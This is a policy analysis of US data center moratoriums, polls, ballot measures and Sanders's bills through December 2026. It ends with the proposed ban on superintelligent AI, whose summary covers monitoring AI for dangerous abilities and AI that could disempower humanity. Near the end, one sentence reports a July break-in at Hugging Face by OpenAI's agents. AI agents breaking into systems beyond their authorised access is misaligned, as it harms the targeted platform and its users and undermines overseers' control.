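By early December 2026, Congress had not voted on Sanders's bill, but several local governments and one state had paused data center projects, mostly because of concerns about electricity, water and noise. They rarely cited job losses from AI, the main subject of Sanders's February speech.

### Local pauses

Denver's announcement in February, which Sanders welcomed, followed a similar move in Maryland. On 2 February 2026 the Baltimore County Council voted unanimously to pause data center permits until the end of the year at the latest, according to S&P Global. The council also told the county's planning board to submit a study by 1 October. In the separate city of Baltimore, the council president, Zeke Cohen, proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers of 10 MW or more, half the size threshold in Sanders's bill. City agencies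 would use the year to study where and how companies should build them. Another Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July.

Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey said that half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Totals like this are hard to interpret because they combine moratoriums, which temporarily stop every project, with rejections, which stop a single project, often permanently.

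Some local pauses have run into legal trouble. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after two weeks and paid a developer's legal fees. A pause that survives may just move the project to the next county. The town that refused it avoids the noise and the demand on its water supply, but its residents can still pay higher capacity prices if the new site is on the same regional grid. Moving a data center also doesn't slow AI, so scattered local pauses don't protect workers from automation.

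### Maine's veto and New York's pause

As of 25 June 2026, no state had a pause in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026). Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because of a project already under way.

Any legislature that wants a halt has to decide whether to exempt such projects. Exempting them protects money that companies have already spent and makes lawsuits less likely, but it encourages developers to start work before the law passes. Sanders's bill does not exempt them.

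On 4 June, New York's legislature approved a one-year moratorium on new large data centers, along with measures to protect households, as French (2026) reported in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. Two days before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) listed the main provisions, under which the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers for a year, set energy efficiency goals for them, and define their utility rate class. A rate class is a group of customers who pay the same prices, so a separate class would make it easier to charge data centers for the costs they cause. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to approve the bill.

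Hochul acted on her own instead. On 14 July she signed an executive order imposing a one-year pause, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. It applies to "hyperscale" data centers, which typically have thousands of servers, according to ABC News' *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul to sign moratorium on data centers* (2026), but smaller sites can go ahead. The order stops new permits, so a company that already had all its permits can presumably keep building.

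State officials are supposed to use the year to write rules that protect residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. In King (2026), *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, Hochul says that progress shouldn't bring higher utility bills, a smaller water supply or more noise, but she doesn't mention automation.

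Hochul kept negotiating with legislators over their broader bill, which Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) presented as a possible model for other governors. In September she added transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to Hallum's *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (2026).

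Supporters of the bill still wanted more than the order. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December and that State Senator Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a rally that day. A law would be harder to undo than the order, which a governor can withdraw at any time. The bill could also extend the halt by about five months, from July to December 2027, if its one-year freeze starts when Hochul signs it and she signs in December 2026.

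| Place | What the pause covers | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County, Maryland | Data center permits | Until the end of 2026 at the latest | Adopted in February 2026 |
| City of Baltimore | New data centers of 10 MW or more | 1 year | Proposed |
| Maine | New data centers | 18 months | Vetoed |
| New York, executive order | New permits for hyperscale data centers | 1 year from July 2026 | In effect |
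| New York, bill | Permits for new large data centers | 1 year | Passed by the legislature, on its way to the governor |

It is too early to look for an effect on New Yorkers' electricity bills. A large data center takes a year or more to build, so a project that couldn't get a permit in July would not have been using power by December anyway. The pause could affect prices sooner only by changing forecasts of future demand.

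### What the polls measure

Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area and that nearly half are "strongly opposed" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The strength of this opposition helps explain the local pauses, because people with strong views are more likely to attend council meetings and vote on a single issue.

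After the midterm elections in November, Sanders wrote on X that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium, and that Democrats had "no more excuses". Gallup's result doesn't establish that a majority wants a moratorium, because the question was about data centers "in their area". Some people who oppose a data center nearby may have no objection to one in a distant industrial park. Others may want data centers to pay more for electricity, or want a local vote on each project, without wanting to stop construction everywhere.

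Pollsters could test Sanders's claim by asking whether Congress should stop all construction of AI data centers until it passes AI laws. The answers would probably still depend on whether they mentioned construction jobs, electricity bills or China in the question.

Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two out of three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll measured worry about AI, not support for any particular law, but it suggests that Sanders can appeal to fears about AI itself as well as to anger about utility bills.

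### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in several states also decided on data centers directly, and Newsweek published two counts of the results. Nine days after the election, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) counted 41 measures in 10 states, including California, Florida, Illinois and New Jersey. Voters backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one. In December, Giella wrote that voters had helped pass 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers.

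Both counts show only one loss for restrictions, but the later count has six more wins, most likely because it includes local measures that the earlier one missed or whose results came in late. Restrictions won about 98% of the time in both counts.

That is a remarkable record, but the places that voted aren't a random sample of the country. Campaigners usually try to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win, and a town with no planned data center has little reason to hold a vote. The measures also ranged from limits to outright bans, and none could have imposed a national halt, since the United States doesn't hold national referendums.

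It is harder to tell whether data centers changed who won. Edwards cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats. But Republicans lost heavily nationwide, so if the strongest supporters were mostly Republicans, many would have lost anyway.

Suppose 10% of Republican lawmakers and 2% of Democratic ones lose, regardless of their position on data centers. If 80 of the 100 strongest supporters of data centers are Republicans, about 8 of the 100 will lose. If only 20 of the 100 strongest opponents are Republicans, about 4 will lose. Supporting data centers would seem to double a lawmaker's risk of defeat even though it had no effect. A better test would compare Republicans who supported data centers with Republicans in similar districts who opposed them.

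Opposing data centers didn't guarantee success either. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, backed a moratorium and lost to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed. El-Sayed had also warned voters about data centers, so it's hard to tell from that race how much the issue helped either candidate.

### Support for the bill in Congress

Sanders introduced his bill in March without cosponsors (U.S. Congress, 2026), and by 5 November no other senator had signed on. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House companion on 24 June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez). It had 14 by the end of August and 20 by 5 November. Including Ocasio-Cortez, 21 members had backed the House bill by then, less than a tenth of the 218 votes needed for a majority of the full House.

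All the sponsors named by the end of August were Democrats, but not all came from liberal states. Two represented Alabama, one Tennessee and one Indiana. In *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), Rep. Terri Sewell's office gives the demand for water and other public resources, including in her Alabama district, as a reason for her support, and also mentions protecting workers.

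In December 2025, more than 200 organizations asked Congress for a national halt. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced that the number had grown to more than 520 by 11 June 2026. The groups included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns on banking rules.

The most influential new supporter was Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received Ocasio-Cortez's bill. He endorsed a national moratorium the day she introduced the bill, at a meeting on eight less ambitious bills about data centers and the power grid. He called those bills "a useful first step" but not nearly enough, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026).

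Rep. Frank Pallone wants something narrower than Sanders does. He supports a halt until lawmakers can make sure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills" (Pallone's office, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Congress could meet that condition without addressing automation. Pallone was not among the bill's sponsors at the end of August.

A month later Pallone told Siegel that he would first try for federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity rates, with a moratorium as a fallback if those efforts failed. His staff had spent four months questioning companies including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta about their energy use and environmental effects. His position resembles the argument for a halt as leverage, but he wants to use the threat to get rules on data centers rather than protection for workers.

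Democratic leaders were more cautious. House leader Hakeem Jeffries said on 30 June that a moratorium was "not a position that I've articulated at this moment", as Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. On 14 July, Senate leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders that Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but "have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Kathy Castor of Florida, the top Democrat on the energy subcommittee, opposed a moratorium outright.

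By September, candidates across the country were campaigning on a pause or a ban, and Jeffries was still avoiding a clear answer. Mitch Jones of Food and Water Watch warns in NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* that party leaders will face "an immediate backlash from their base" if they settle for a weak policy. Becca Balint, a progressive representative from Sanders's state of Vermont, had not taken a position either. She spoke of "competing interests" and said voters wanted lawmakers to slow down and think the policy through.

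### Rival bills on electricity costs

The only major federal bill on data centers' energy use to gain much support was the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure they need, but states could reject it. Castor wrote the House bill with Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, led the effort in the Senate.

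The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in July, and the full House passed it "overwhelmingly", according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). On 17 September, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it as too weak and offered an alternative (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy*). Chuck Schumer, another Democrat, called the bill "toothless". Heinrich could block it alone because the Senate's quick route for passing legislation requires that no senator object.

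Republicans could still have scheduled a longer debate and a recorded vote. A week later, some were discussing whether to prioritize the bill but had not decided, Everett (2026) reported in *Some Republicans push to prioritize Husted data center bill*.

Lawmakers have proposed several other alternatives to a halt:

| Bill | Supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Castor, Evans, Husted | Make states consider charging data centers the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them |
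| GRID Savings Act | Democrats | Make data centers that need at least 150 MW pay the grid costs they cause |
| GRID Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Stop new data centers of at least 20 MW from connecting to the grid, so that they need their own power |
| No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act | Hawley | End special tax breaks for large technology companies that build in low-income areas |
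| No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act | Rashida Tlaib and other Democrats | Keep AI data centers off federal land |

The GRID Act is the strictest of the electricity bills and would protect households from most of the costs of serving new data centers. But it would rule out the savings that a large new customer can bring where the grid has spare capacity, and it could increase pollution if companies burned gas to generate their own power.

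None of the five bills addresses job losses from AI. If Congress passed all of them, companies would pay more for electricity and might build data centers more slowly, but employers could automate as much work as before.

### Hawley's call for a moratorium

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Eight days later, Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal data center moratorium (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). He included it in a list of what his party should do in its last six weeks in the majority, along with cutting off money for Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax.

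A spokesperson said Hawley wanted the halt to last until Congress passed a "bill of rights" guaranteeing no rate increases, according to the copy of Merino's article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. One law on electricity prices could meet his condition, but Sanders's halt would last until Congress had also passed laws on AI safety and jobs.

Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) discussed other senators who might join them. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, had said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, had called for a statewide one after visiting a site where OpenAI plans a data center. He would let projects go ahead if they didn't raise water or electricity bills, cause pollution, or involve secret agreements or special deals for developers. Blumenthal had worked with Hawley on stricter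 rules but hadn't publicly supported a total halt.

The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a national moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response" to a real problem. He would rather make developers pay the extra costs they cause. He also warned against confusing lawmakers who want to hold the industry accountable with those who would halt construction nationwide. Marshall and Warnock, for example, were on the list of possible allies, but neither had endorsed a national halt.

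On 17 November, supporters of Sanders's bill held a press conference outside the Capitol. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, demanded a nationwide moratorium and accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch" on AI, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about energy costs and pollution. Two newly elected Democrats, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, also called for a moratorium.

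McGovern's support could matter more than most members' because he is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms for bringing most major bills to the floor. He has said members should at least get to vote on a moratorium. But the committee usually follows the speaker, who is likely to be Jeffries.

The next day Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, still firmly opposed a pause, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Top House Republican stands firm against data center bans*. He will lose the chairmanship in January, probably to Pallone.

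But President Trump will still be in office. In September he urged the country to "let Data Reign" and called communities that oppose data centers "backwards and poor", according to NOTUS. He has been more open to making companies pay for their power and said he would have signed the Ratepayer Protection Act.

### Sixty votes and a veto

Bills that haven't become law expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to introduce theirs again. Democrats will then decide which bills get hearings and votes, but Sanders's supporters would still face three obstacles.

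1. **A majority in the House.** Democrats will have one, but most of them had not endorsed the bill by November, and their leader had avoided doing so.
2. **Sixty votes in the Senate.** A senator can delay most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate. If Democrats had 52 seats, for example, and every one of them supported a moratorium, they would still need eight Republicans. Hawley is the only one who has called for a national halt.
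3. **The president's signature.** If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With everyone voting, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators.

Democrats could avoid the 60-vote requirement by using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Sen­ate but is limited to measures that mainly affect federal spending, taxes or debt. A tax on data centers might qualify, but a ban on building them almost certainly would not. Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too.

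A stronger version of the Ratepayer Protection Act has a better chance of becoming law than a halt on new data centers, because the House and the president have both supported a weaker version. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that Democrats would probably push for mandatory federal rules. He also expected someone to propose a moratorium again but was unsure how much support it would get. In July, Siegel thought aggressive regulation was unlikely to become law even under divided government.

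Tim Profeta of Duke University told Edwards he wouldn't be surprised if new Democratic leaders paused data centers while they worked out a policy. But he expected them to look for ways to let construction continue, judging by the Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey. Both governors have announced stricter rules for data centers.

### The speech of 2 December 2026

Sanders returned to the subject in the Senate on 2 December, now emphasizing AI itself more than data centers. "Yes, in my view AI is a national emergency," he said (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). (Giella dates the speech to a Tuesday, but 2 December was a Wednesday.) Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so his statement had no legal effect, and no vote followed.

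Sanders asked Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that is much more capable than people. In August he had already written to Amodei, Zuckerberg and Sam Altman of OpenAI, asking them to pause AI development voluntarily. He warned that if they didn't act, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will", according to Common Dreams.

On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee later that month and, Gioino reports, hasn't moved since. It too will expire in January, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it.

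A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists the main provisions:

- **A ban on superintelligence.** Nobody could develop or deploy it.
- **A pause on advanced AI.** Development would stop until a new federal regulator was operating and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
- **A new cabinet-level agency.** It would monitor advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise it.
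- **Penalties.** People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves the company.
- **International agreements.** The United States would try to prevent superintelligence everywhere, using tools such as export controls.

The definition of superintelligence may cause problems. The summary applies the term to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Sanders's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a higher bar, describing systems that "surpass human intelligence".

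The difference matters because GPT-5.4's results on the GDPval test suggest that some AI systems may already meet the lower standard. A company could argue that the test's tasks were short and well defined and that no model can yet do a whole job. If a court disagreed, the permanent ban could cover products people use every day, although the sponsors seem to have more powerful systems in mind.

The data center moratorium would slow AI only indirectly. A pause on development would apply to AI research itself, wherever in the country the servers were, and the superintelligence bill also has much tougher penalties. But the pause would probably be harder to enforce, because officials can see an unfinished data center far more easily than a research project inside a company.

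The new bill promises workers less than the data center bill, which included a condition on job displacement. The new bill's summary lists no such condition. Its pause on advanced AI would end once the regulator had safety rules and a review process in place. A safe AI model that replaced a million office workers could presumably pass that review.

Sanders's emphasis had also changed by his December speech. In February, he spent much of his time on jobs and on who profits from AI, and said nearly 100 million jobs could be lost. In December, he spoke of "the possible loss of many millions of jobs", but his greatest concern was AI's effect on the future of humanity. He said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people.

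Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, saw the speech as an attempt to make human survival the next political fight over AI. Sanders planned to cite warnings from Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and industry figures including Amodei and Musk. He had raised the risk to human survival before, but it was less central to his argument in February. He could also point to recent events, such as the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which his office had cited when it announced the bill.

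Sanders cited recent failures in banking, air travel and email as possible early signs of a wider breakdown. The Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Sanders acknowledged he was no expert and people might call him an alarmist, but said he "would rather be safe than sorry." That argument is stronger for human extinction than for job losses. Even a small chance of a permanent disaster can justify an expensive precaution. But Congress can still help people after they lose their jobs, so whether a halt is justified depends more on how large and how likely the losses are.

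Sanders has kept up the economic side of his campaign. In the summer he proposed that the government take a stake in AI companies and use it to pay Americans $1,000 a year. For a fast food worker earning the median wage, that would replace about 3% of a year's lost pay.

Sanders is set to chair the HELP Committee again in January, which will let him hold hearings on AI and jobs and call executives to testify. He won't control whether his two main AI bills advance, because the Senate sent both to the Commerce Committee. But the HELP Committee handles labor law, so he could bring up the shorter work week and layoff notices that his staff proposed in October 2025.
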